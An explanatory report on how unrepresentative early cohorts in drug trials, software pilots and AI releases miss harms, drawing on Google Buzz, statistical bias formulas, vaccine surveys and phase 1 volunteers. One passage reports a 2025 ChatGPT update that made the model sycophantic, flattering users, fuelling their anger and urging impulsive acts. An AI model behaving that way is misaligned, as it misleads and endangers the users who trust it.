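# Unrepresentative early cohorts: who is in the first trials, pilots and releases, and which harms they miss

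## What is an early cohort, and what is it supposed to reveal?

Makers of drugs, software and AI systems usually release a new product to successively larger groups, checking for harm before each expansion. This is called staged exposure. The early cohort is the people, sites or machines exposed to the product before its wide release. The eventual population is everyone who will be exposed to it after wide release, including people the makers did not plan for. Staged exposure relies on the inference that a product that did not hurt the first group will probably not hurt the rest. The strength of that inference depends a great deal on who was in the first group, which usually consists of healthy volunteers, selected patients, employees, enthusiasts or vetted testers.

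### Google Buzz

Google Buzz, a social network added to Gmail in 2010, illustrates the difficulty well, partly because Google and its critics both publicly discussed how the testing had gone. According to *In re Google Buzz*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that complained to regulators, Google launched Buzz on 9 February and built each user's initial network from the people they emailed and chatted with most. Other Gmail users could see the resulting lists, and search engines also indexed them if the user had a Google profile.

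Google had tested all this. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Steady Buzz of Changes*, the company said it had found no problems when 20,000 of its own employees used Buzz, and CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010) reported that the trial had spread from the design team through wider and wider circles of staff. What Google left out was its "Trusted Tester" network, whose members are friends and family of employees. Todd Jackson, the product manager, admitted as much to the BBC, as ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* relates. (An unnamed source told CNET that some outsiders had seen Buzz in Google's usability lab, so "employees only" may be slightly too strong.)

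Complaints began within a day. On the Thursday of launch week, Google made the checkbox for hiding one's list easier to find. Two days later it replaced automatic following with suggestions of people to follow. Jackson explained the change in a blog post quoted in Out-Law News' *Google says sorry and changes Buzz after privacy outcry*. He also conceded that testing among employees had not been sufficient, according to GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010).

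The trial lacked users who needed to keep their frequent correspondents secret, or who were in danger from them. MIT Technology Review described a woman with an anonymous blog about surviving rape and abuse by her husband, who found that Buzz had made her ex-husband and his friends her followers. Geoff Duncan of Digital Trends quoted a blogger, apparently the same woman, who used the name Harriet Jacobs and said her abusive ex-husband was her third most frequent contact, after her boyfriend and her mother. Evgeny Morozov, then at Georgetown University, worried about activists in authoritarian countries, where the police would want to know their contacts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, announced a settlement with Google in 2011 and said the company had received thousands of complaints about the exposure of contacts, including ex-spouses, patients,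 students and employers.

Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said at the time that Buzz had not disclosed anyone's personal information. That is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that users' most frequent contacts became public by default, though Google settled without admitting a violation. Google's repair was quick, but Joseph Bonneau, a Cambridge researcher, pointed out to MIT Technology Review that nothing could undo what Buzz had exposed in its first week.

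### The usual stages, and what each is for

Medicine has the most formal version of staged exposure. The table below takes its legal definitions from *Phases of an investigation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It takes its durations from *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States.

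| Stage | Who takes part | Usual length | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients with the condition | Several months to 2 years | Whether the drug works for that condition, and its common short-term side effects |
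| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | 1 to 4 years | The overall balance of benefit and risk, with a better chance of catching rare or late side effects |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients in studies, alongside ordinary prescribing | After approval | Harms that the earlier phases missed |

Phase 1 trials usually enroll healthy volunteers, except for cancer drugs, which researchers test first in patients with the cancer the drug is meant to treat. Healthy volunteers make sense for studying dose, but much less sense for studying what the drug does to a frail person who takes several other drugs. Nobody running a phase 1 trial claims to have settled that second question.

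Fewer people take a new drug before approval than many patients would guess. Under ICH E1, an international guideline on drugs for long-term use, the total is about 1,500. Actual numbers have been close to that. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, summarised a Dutch and British analysis of 161 drugs approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010. The average was about 1,700 people per drug, and for 12% of the drugs it was under 500. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) therefore treats the discovery of new adverse events after approval as a normal part of a drug's history.

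Software companies follow a looser sequence, and no regulator required Google to complete it before launching Buzz. It typically begins with dogfooding, in which employees use the product before outsiders do. In PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), Lauren Weinstein, who runs the mailing list, called dogfooding an excellent way to find technical deficiencies but said it can be very bad at predicting how people outside the company will react. Vetted testers may come next, such as Google's Trusted Testers or outsiders invited into a usability lab, and they show whether people who didn't build the product can use it. An opt-in beta, an early version for people who ask for it, adds direct feedback and a wider range of devices and habits.

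*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers who keep services running, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version (the canary) and compare it with the rest (the control). The purpose is to catch defects that appear only with real traffic while they affect few requests. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, compared with 20% in a full launch. An A/B test has the same structure, but companies tend to use it to learn which version people prefer.

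AI developers have borrowed most of this and put some steps of their own in front. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT, its chatbot:

- Automated evaluations run the model on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, as a proxy for usefulness.
- Experienced staff chat with it at length, to notice oddities that the automated scores miss.
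- Safety evaluations look mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also check its answers on subjects such as suicide.
- For frontier models and risky new products, red teams, inside and outside the company, try to make the model misbehave.
- A small share of users then gets the update in an A/B test.

No opt-in stage figured in that list, and OpenAI said it was planning to add one in some cases.

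The way people enter the cohort changes along the software sequence, but not in medicine. Employees and beta testers are included because they joined a company or asked for a product. In a canary release or A/B test, the company assigns users, who need not volunteer or even know they are included. These later groups are therefore much closer to the eventual population, provided the company does not pick an unusual slice of it.

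### Selection and harm modifiers

Selection is any process, deliberate or not, that makes some people likelier than others to end up in the early cohort. It always happens to some degree, and often it does no damage. A trial whose volunteers all live in one city is selective, but if the drug acts alike in every city the selection costs nothing. Trouble starts when selection works on a harm modifier, meaning a feature of a person, use or setting that changes how likely or how severe the harm is. For Buzz, having an ex-husband to hide from was a harm modifier. (The next section works through the arithmetic of when such a gap gives the wrong answer.)

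An unrepresentative cohort can also make a test safer, if its members are more sensitive to harm than the wider population. Miners carried canaries, the birds that gave canary releases their name, for this reason. Google's chapter notes that the birds were smaller than the miners and breathed faster, so gas affected them sooner.

A cohort can differ from the eventual population in its people, in what they do with the product, or in the setting where they use it. The three often occur together, but the distinction matters because recruiting different people will not fix a difference in use. Age and illness are differences in people. Use differs when a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a condition nobody studied, or when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to leave a marriage. Setting differs because trial staff watch phase 1 volunteers closely, while a patient at home may not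 see a doctor for months. Servers can also differ in setting. Google's engineers warn that a canary server with a different kernel, or on an overloaded stretch of network, may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

Buzz probably involved all three. Weinstein, who acknowledged having no inside information, suspected that Google's very open internal culture had kept its staff from seeing how carefully most people keep parts of their lives separate. That is a difference in setting. There may also have been a difference in use. If employees tried Buzz on their work mailboxes, their most frequent contacts would have been colleagues, and a public list of colleagues reveals very little. Among 20,000 people, some must have had a violent former partner, but perhaps none of them had that partner among the contacts in the mailbox they tested.

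### Four reasons a harm goes unseen

An unrepresentative cohort is only one explanation for a missed harm. A table in the FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease* lists four limits of trials before approval: short duration, a narrow population, a narrow set of indications (the conditions the drug is tested for, which may differ from those doctors later use it for) and small size. To include software and AI in the comparison, this report combines the narrow population and narrow indications into one reason and adds a failure of measurement. The four reasons are then the wrong people (which here includes the wrong uses and settings), too few people, too short a time, and the wrong measurement.

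The following sections sort cases of missed harm this way because only the first fault, having the wrong people, is a fault of representativeness. A company whose early cohort perfectly matched its eventual population would correct that fault but not the other three.

The size of a cohort limits which harms it can reveal. If a harm strikes each person independently with probability p, the chance that all n members escape it is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a clean result can reasonably exclude only rates above that. For example, according to ICH E1, if 100 patients take a drug for a year without a serious adverse event, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3%. For the average European drug in the Prescrire figures, with 1,700 people, the limit is about 1 in 570. A cohort of that size would miss a harm that strikes 1 person in 10,000 about 84% of the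 time. Whether this matters depends on how many people are exposed later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, and 1 in 10,000 of them is 50,000 people.

A harm that takes a year of use to appear will not show up in a one-month trial, however many people take part. The copy of ICH E1 published by the PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, calls for following some patients for twelve months because certain serious effects may emerge only after more than six. Of the drugs for long-term use in the analysis that Prescrire summarised, only 30% had been tested for at least twelve months in more than 1,000 people. Timing also matters in software, though over shorter periods. Google's engineers advise against ending a canary after a handful of queries, or running one only at quiet hours, because performance defects usually appear only under heavy load.

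The ChatGPT update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing three days later, is a clear case of measuring the wrong thing. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had run an A/B test on real users, who liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users tend to rate flattery highly. Even a perfectly random sample of ChatGPT's users would have produced the same favourable results.

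It is harder to tell whether the trial of Google Buzz had the wrong people or measured the wrong things. *Google Buzzkill* (2010), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, blamed the cohort, arguing that a more diverse range of users would have been likelier to raise the problems. CNET was less sure and offered three possibilities: nobody in the trial brought up privacy, Google never asked its outside testers about it, or engineers heard the concern and dismissed it. Only the first would mean the trial had the wrong people. Dana Chisnell, a usability consultant, gave some reason to suspect the measurement when she told MIT Technology Review that user research at the time mostly checked mechanical tasks, such as whether people could work out how to add a friend. But ordinary Gmail users complained unprompted within a day, so the choice of testers is the likelier main reason,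 unless the engineers had heard the same complaint from colleagues and dismissed it.

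## When does a skewed cohort give the wrong answer about harm?

A skewed cohort gives a wrong estimate of harm only when the skew involves a harm modifier, and a short formula shows why.

### The bias formula

Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, write the error in a trial's estimate of harm as a sum over groups of patients:

bias = sum over groups of (share in cohort − share in population) × harm in that group

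To calculate the bias in a cohort's estimate of harm, take the difference between each group's share of the cohort and its share of the population, multiply it by the chance that the product harms a member of that group, and add up the results. Shares add up to 100% in both the cohort and the population, so the differences add up to zero. If every group faces the same chance of harm, the bias is therefore zero, however skewed the cohort is. Abaluck and colleagues give a surname beginning with K as an example of a trait not worth worrying about. They applied the formula to cancer drugs and predicted about 15% more harm among the intended patients than among those in the trials.

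Suppose that 10% of a product's eventual users are high-risk, with a 2% chance of harm, and that the other 90% have a 0.1% chance. The true rate of harm is 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1%, or 0.29%. If only 1% of the early cohort is high-risk, its expected rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%, which is about two-fifths of the true rate. The formula gives the gap directly as (0.01 − 0.10) × 2% + (0.99 − 0.90) × 0.1%, or about −0.17 percentage points.

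The number of users doesn't enter that calculation, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the error. A cohort of ten thousand would produce about 12 cases where a representative one would produce 29, and a cohort of a million would produce about 1,190 instead of 2,900. A larger cohort only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate. With one case among a thousand users, the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to above 0.5%, which includes the true rate of 0.29%. With 12 cases among ten thousand, it is roughly 0.06% to 0.21%, which excludes the true rate. At a million, it is 0.11% to 0.13%.

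The bias can also disappear by chance, when a shortage of one vulnerable group offsets a surplus of another. Abaluck and colleagues point out that such a trial could estimate a drug's harms correctly and still get its net benefit wrong, because the groups may not differ in benefit the way they differ in harm.

### Why more users do not fix it

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how little size helps. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a question that colleagues had put to him, which is whether to trust a small random survey with many refusals or a huge dataset that nobody sampled at random. His answer is an identity for the error of any sample average:

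cohort average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population, and Meng calls it the difficulty of the problem. If everyone had the same outcome, σ would be zero and a sample of one person would be enough. For a harm that people either suffer or don't, at a rate p, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.054 in the worked example.

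The middle term measures the quantity of data and depends only on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. It falls slowly as the sample grows, from about 10 when the sample holds 1% of the population to 1 when it holds half, and reaches zero when the sample includes everyone. A million users is therefore a lot for a product that two million people will use, but rather little for one that will reach a billion.

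Meng measures data quality with ρ, the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the entire population between being in the sample and having the outcome. If the people a product would harm are less likely than others to be in the cohort, ρ is negative and the cohort understates the harm; if they are more likely, ρ is positive and the cohort overstates it. Under random selection, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size in a population of N people.

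Suppose the product in the example will eventually have 100 million users, and a million of them form the early cohort. The error of −0.17 points then implies that ρ is about −0.003. Although most researchers would dismiss a correlation that weak, it makes the estimate from the million users no more accurate, in mean squared error, than one from a random sample of about 990 people. The cohort of ten thousand is equivalent to a random sample of about 950, so the other 990,000 users add only as much information as 40 people chosen at random.

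Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. He also showed that if ρ stays fixed, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern again in 2024. Estimates of Trump's vote in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming fell within the expected margin of two standard deviations, while those in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, were off by more than ten standard deviations.

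The identity is algebra and holds for any sample, but nobody can use it to detect an error in advance. Nobody can calculate ρ from the cohort alone, because the cohort has no data on the people outside it. The calculation also needs the true average, which pollsters get on election night but the maker of a new product usually gets only after wide release, if at all.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

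Covid-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check survey accuracy, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses while several surveys asked people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count from January to May 2021.

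| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Through the Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | By text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | By post, for a standing panel | 4 points |

The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. In April, its estimates from 250,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as estimates from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A 5% error in the CDC's count would change the two big surveys' overestimates by only about 3 points in either direction.

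Bradley and colleagues trace part of the error to education. After the Facebook survey's own adjustments, 21% of its respondents had gone no further than high school, compared with 39% of American adults, and it had too many people with postgraduate degrees. In the Census survey, vaccination ranged from 39% in the least educated group to 67% in the most educated. Applying the bias formula to their figures for all four education groups gives an overestimate of about 3 points, but the Facebook survey was about 11 points too high at the time, so most of the error must have come from other things. The 3 points is rough because the vaccination rates come from a survey that was itself too high. The Census survey adjusted for both education and race and still overestimated by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect political allegiance and rural residence, but neither big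 survey recorded respondents' politics. A company that compares its testers with its expected customers on age and sex may also fail to measure the traits that skew its results.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* found a similar result in India, where a survey with a median sample of 25,000 overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 by 14. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the benchmark.

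*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the data defect correlation was designed for sampling bias and does not account for other survey errors, and that it cannot show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. The first objection is fair, and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculated correlation, ρ, also includes measurement errors, such as those caused by question wording. Similarly, a low count of harm in an early cohort may mean that the harmed people are missing from the cohort, or that they are in it but not reporting the harm. The objection about trends is weaker in this case, because both big surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

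### What a clean result rules out

The cohorts discussed so far showed some harm, but too little. Quite often a cohort shows none. When none of n people is harmed, the result excludes, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this calculation, which we used earlier, the rule of three.

A clean result among 3,000 testers therefore leaves a rate of up to about 0.1% possible. But the rule assumes that the testers resemble the people the rate describes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, using the number of people in the subgroup. If 30 of the 3,000 testers are high-risk, as in the worked example, their rate could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. The exact figure is 9.5%, because the rule is an approximation that is slightly less accurate for small groups. *Statistical design considerations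 for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 30 clean results leave a rate of up to 14% possible.

High-risk people will make up 10% of the eventual users, so a 10% rate of harm among them would by itself produce an overall rate of 1%, ten times the limit that the 3,000 testers seemed to establish. The 10% rate is an upper limit, not a forecast. The true high-risk rate in the example is 2%, and even at that rate there is a 55% chance that all thirty high-risk testers are unharmed.

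The rule also assumes that someone was looking for harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harms were before accepting a statement that a drug was safe.

### Thin coverage and missing coverage

Thirty high-risk testers out of 3,000 is thin coverage, but a larger cohort can make up for it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 2% harm, a maker needs about 150 high-risk people. A representative cohort of 1,500 would contain that many, but a cohort that is only 1% high-risk would need 15,000 people. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that, with the present pattern of enrolment, cancer trials would have to be twice as large to measure harm in the riskiest 30% of patients as well as representative trials could. Trials that large would be expensive, but a sponsor could pay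 for them.

If a cohort includes nobody from the high-risk group, making it larger won't reveal that group's risk. Suppose the missing group is a tenth of the population and everyone else has a 0.1% chance of harm. The cohort will show a rate of about 0.1% whether it has a thousand users or ten million, and whether the missing group's chance of harm is zero, 2% or 50%. Without other knowledge about the missing group, the data can establish only that the overall rate is between 0.09% and 10.09%. Giving some members more weight, the usual way to repair a skewed cohort, doesn't help because the cohort has nobody from the missing group to weight.

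The limits shrink as the missing group gets smaller. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where 99% of the population reports no burglaries. If they are telling the truth, burglaries must be rare, even if some of the silent 1% have had one. That helps to estimate the average for the city, but not the risk to the silent 1%.

The maker can't always tell whether a trial included only a few patients of a particular kind or none at all. Abaluck and colleagues observe that trials seldom collect systematic data on patients' other illnesses, and that the patients at greatest risk may rarely or never enrol. A trial report can therefore show many participants over 75 even if none of them were frail.

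### Relative and absolute harm

Some findings hold up better than others when a cohort is skewed. A product's absolute harm is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, and its relative harm is the ratio of the two. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a benefit, the prevention of strokes by drugs that lower blood pressure. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times what it would have been, both in people whose risk was 15 in 1,000 and in people whose risk was 200 in 1,000. That meant 6 fewer strokes per 1,000 people in the lower-risk group and 80 fewer in the higher-risk group.

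Harm can work the same way. Suppose the product in the worked example triples everyone's risk of an injury that also happens without it.

| | Risk without the product | Risk with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points |
| Other users | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3 | 0.1 points |
| Early cohort, 1% high-risk | 0.06% | 0.18% | 3 | 0.12 points |
| Eventual population, 10% high-risk | 0.145% | 0.435% | 3 | 0.29 points |

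The cohort gives the right risk ratio but a badly wrong number of injuries. A maker could find the true figure by multiplying that ratio by the eventual users' background risk, if both were known. But measuring the ratio requires a comparison group, which canary releases and controlled trials have but ordinary opt-in betas lack.

A constant ratio is also an assumption, and for some harms it is clearly false. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example. One chamber in six is loaded, so playing kills one-sixth of the people who would otherwise have lived, whatever their health. For players whose background risk of death is 1%, the risk rises to 17.5%, a ratio of 17.5. For players with a background risk of 20%, it rises to 33%, a ratio of less than 2. In both groups, playing multiplies the chance of survival by five-sixths. A maker would have to know something about how a harm comes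 about before deciding which measure to carry over.

Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is usually easier to generalise, because correcting it requires information only on the traits that change the product's effect. Other measures may also need correcting for every trait that predicts the outcome and is more common in one population than the other. In the worked example, the same trait needs correcting for either way, because being high-risk both changes the product's effect and predicts the outcome.

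UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people aged 40 to 69, offers some evidence that a very skewed cohort can still give roughly the right relative risk. Only 5.5% of the people invited took part. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020) compares it with English and Scottish health surveys in which 68% took part on average. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked were 2.04 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as those who never had, and the ratio in the surveys was 1.99. Absolute death rates from cardiovascular disease and cancer were markedly lower in UK Biobank, though some of that gap may reflect timing, since many of the survey participants had joined in earlier years. The link between smoking and lung cancer was also weaker in UK Biobank. These results are less reassuring for a small trial of something new, because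 the effects of smoking are already well known and a cohort of half a million includes at least some people of most kinds.

The situation in the table is common in drug trials. Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, point out that a drug with the same relative effects for everyone will still cause different absolute harms in patients whose background risks differ. They compared trials for 21 conditions with routine care in Wales. For the median condition, trials had 0.60 times as many serious adverse events as expected from routine-care patients of the same age and sex.

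### When skew exaggerates harm

A skewed cohort can also overstate harm. If 30% of the cohort in the worked example were high-risk instead of 1%, the cohort's rate of harm would be 0.67%, more than twice the true rate. A maker might then delay or abandon a product whose actual risk was acceptable.

A single cohort can also understate some risks and overstate others. UK Biobank's participants died less often of heart disease and cancer than the people in the comparison surveys, but their suicide rate was higher. There were few suicides, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that UK Biobank understates every risk because it is a "healthy" cohort.

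Even the direction of the error can be hard to guess. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys of Covid-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. Most overestimated it, by as much as 17.8 points, but seven of the eight that began before July 2021 underestimated it.

A cohort that is more sensitive than the eventual population, like the miners' canaries, can still give a useful upper limit on the rate of harm. If a product harms 2% of a cohort made up entirely of high-risk users, it should harm no more than about 2% of the eventual population, provided the maker has correctly identified who is at high risk.

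## How do trial participants differ from the patients treated later?

Trial participants are usually healthier than the patients who later take the drug because of how they are selected. In phase 1, healthy people choose whether to volunteer. In later phases, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) sets the eligibility rules, doctors choose which patients to invite, patients accept or refuse, and only some hospitals take part.

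### Healthy volunteers

In slides for the National Institutes of Health, Jill Fisher, who works on social medicine and bioethics at the University of North Carolina, gives two reasons for using healthy people in drug trials. They face less risk than patients would, and researchers can more easily separate a drug's effects from other symptoms when the person taking it isn't ill.

For their HealthyVOICES project, Fisher and her colleagues recruited 178 people in phase 1 trials at seven American clinics in 2013 and followed them for three years. *Healthy volunteers in US phase I clinical trials* (Kalbaugh, Kalbaugh and colleagues, 2021) reports that 74% were men and 68% belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The median age was 39, and nearly half had household incomes below $25,000. Only 15% were 50 or older, although many drugs are meant mainly for older people.

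Only 21% of the 178 volunteers were in their first trial, and about a quarter had already completed more than ten. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* reports that they had enrolled in 1,948 phase 1 trials between them. About a third described trials as their full-time job, and this group completed a median of eight more over the next three years. These figures probably exaggerate how often a typical volunteer enrolls, because researchers who recruit inside a clinic are more likely to meet frequent participants than one-time ones. But they are a fair guide to who fills the places in a trial, which is what matters for its results.

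Repeat volunteering may select for people who tolerate drugs well, because anyone whom a trial made badly ill has a good reason not to return. Kalbaugh and colleagues found that people who had completed more trials were more likely to keep applying, though the need for money could explain that too. *Review of Adverse Events*, a review of Fisher's book about repeat volunteers, describes how they watch their diet, sleep and stress, limit drugs and alcohol, and "detox" after each study so that they will qualify for the next. During a trial they live at the clinic on a prescribed diet, according to CMORE, a research project on the ethics of these trials, whereas few patients at home live under such controlled conditions.

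Some side effects may also go unreported. Volunteers who have side effects can lose their place in a trial, and McManus and Fisher (2018) interviewed 131 volunteers for *To report or not to report* out of concern that this leads people to keep quiet. In the interviews behind *Appraising harm in phase I trials*, volunteers largely played down their side effects, denied them or blamed something else. In *The Dark Side of the Model*, a chapter on the validity of phase 1 trials, Fisher argues that clinics and drug companies also have an incentive to make drugs look safe. Interviews can't show how many side effects go unreported. If many do, recruiting a more typical group of paid volunteers would not fix the problem, because it lies in how side effects are measured.

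Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues pooled the results of many phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers and found three serious adverse events per 1,000 participants, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Serious adverse events rare in healthy volunteers participating in Phase I trials*. Half were unrelated to the drugs or the study procedures. This is a good answer to people who call the trials dangerous, as Emanuel argued, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of later patients, who are ill and may take the drug for years.

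Some of this selection is probably harmless. In a Swedish survey, *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials*, only 54% of healthy volunteers said they would probably join a trial of a drug never before given to humans, and those who cared most about a low risk of side effects were the least willing. First-in-human trials therefore attract volunteers who worry less about side effects, but a person's attitude to risk probably has little influence on how their liver processes a drug.

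### Eligibility rules and doctors' choices

The patients a drug is approved for often differ from those who could enter its later-phase trials. Kerstin Vokinger of the University of Zurich and her colleagues compared the trials' published entry rules with the labels of all 263 new drugs that regulators in the United States, the European Union and Switzerland approved from 2012 to 2023. According to HealthDay (2025), the labels were broader overall, especially in the United States. The most common mismatch was in patients' fitness, which differed for 276 of the 278 approved uses in the United States. Disease severity differed for 51% of the American uses and 40% of the Swiss ones.

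A mismatch that occurs 99% of the time doesn't help doctors identify which drugs to worry about. It may show only that regulators leave judgements about patients' fitness to prescribers, while trial sponsors have to write them down. Vokinger and her colleagues compared two sets of criteria, which don't show how many unfit patients later took the drugs. They suggest that regulators could specify how closely each approved population matches the one in the trial.

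The rules also explain less than one might expect. ESMO, the European Society for Medical Oncology, puts the share of cancer patients who are ineligible for a phase 3 trial at about one in five. But in the study by Abaluck and colleagues, which the next part of this section describes, only about 1.1% of older patients receiving drugs for advanced cancer were in a trial. If roughly 80% of such patients are eligible, then about 98 or 99 of every 100 eligible patients never take part, and something other than the rules decides which ones do. (Some of them have a cancer that no trial nearby is studying, so doctors and patients don't make all of these decisions.)

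Doctors make many of the exclusions from trials, and may prefer to invite younger patients with fewer other illnesses even when the rules allow others. Hanlon and colleagues note that investigators routinely leave out people they fear could not manage the burden of a trial, to avoid losing participants partway through. This is reasonable for each patient, since a frail person may well find the extra appointments exhausting, but it also removes the patients most likely to react badly to the drug. Abaluck and colleagues add that doctors may be reluctant to enroll anyone who would need more monitoring, and that companies may not want patients who are likely to develop complications.

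### Who says yes, and where

UK Biobank, a large health study rather than a drug trial, shows the effect of volunteering alone, because no doctor decided whom to approach. The organisers wrote to 9.2 million people who lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres, and only 5.5% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, compared these volunteers with the people who did not take part and with data from national surveys and death records.

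People in the least deprived areas were more than twice as likely to join as those in the most deprived, at 8.3% against 3.1%. The volunteers were also in better health:

| | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 45–54 who smoke | 15% | 22% |
| Men aged 45–54 who are obese | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Men aged 45–54 with cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Women aged 45–54 with cardiovascular disease | 2.4% | 10.3% |

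The gap in deaths was larger still. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among volunteers was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. Cancer diagnoses were only 12% lower for men and 18% lower for women. One likely reason is that people who are already dying don't travel to an assessment centre to give blood samples, but people who will get cancer in five years don't know it and may still go. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compares the volunteers with census records instead, and also finds that they reported better health. Only 4.4% of the volunteers described their health as poor, compared with 9.3% of everyone eligible, even though the volunteers were on average 3.5 years older.

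UK Biobank shows that a study can invite almost everyone of the right age in an area and still recruit people whose death rate is about half the national rate. The size of that gap can't be applied to drug trials, because trials ask more of participants but also offer them a treatment, which may make very sick patients keener to join.

Participation also varies by location. In UK Biobank, it ranged from 4.3% in West Scotland to 9.6% in South West England, even though everyone invited lived fairly near a centre. Trial sponsors recruit from a small number of hospitals and clinics, not chosen at random, and a patient whose hospital runs no trial may never hear of one. The setting can differ as well as the patients, because a hospital equipped for research may monitor its patients more closely.

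### Cancer patients on Medicare

Abaluck and colleagues measured the combined result of all these decisions for cancer drugs. They wanted to know whether trials leave out the patients whom the drugs harm most, in which case the bias formula gives a wrong answer. They couldn't learn this from trial reports, partly because trials record adverse events inconsistently. Instead, they used registry records of cancer diagnoses from 16 American states and regions, linked to the bills that hospitals and doctors send to Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65.

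The researchers first predicted which patients would have serious adverse events. They studied 24,002 people who had started a cancer drug three to six months after diagnosis, and counted a serious adverse event whenever one of them went into hospital mainly for an infection, kidney injury, heart problem or similar complication. A statistical model fitted only to other patients' data predicted each person's monthly risk from 21 long-term conditions, a frailty score, age and sex. Kidney disease and frailty were the strongest predictors. The predicted monthly risk was 1.3% for a patient at the 10th percentile of risk and 6.2% for one at the 90th.

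A frail patient might end up in hospital without taking any drug, so Abaluck and colleagues estimated how much of the risk the drugs caused. They compared patients who had just started treatment with patients at the same point after diagnosis who were about to start. They left out people who began treatment within two months of diagnosis, because hospital admissions surge around then regardless of treatment. Before treatment, 0.96% of patients had a serious event each month. Starting a drug added 2.4 percentage points. The increase was larger for patients with a higher predicted risk, and about half of any difference in predicted risk between two patients was a difference in the harm from the drug.

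For the last step, the team had to identify the patients who had been in trials. Since 2014, bills to Medicare for trial-related care have had to include the trial's registration number. The team looked up each trial in the public registry, and an oncologist read the entries to establish which type and stage of cancer the trial was aimed at, and how many previous treatments its patients were expected to have had. The team then compared 852 participants in 112 trials for breast, lung, pancreatic and kidney cancer with about 157,000 similar patients who had not taken part.

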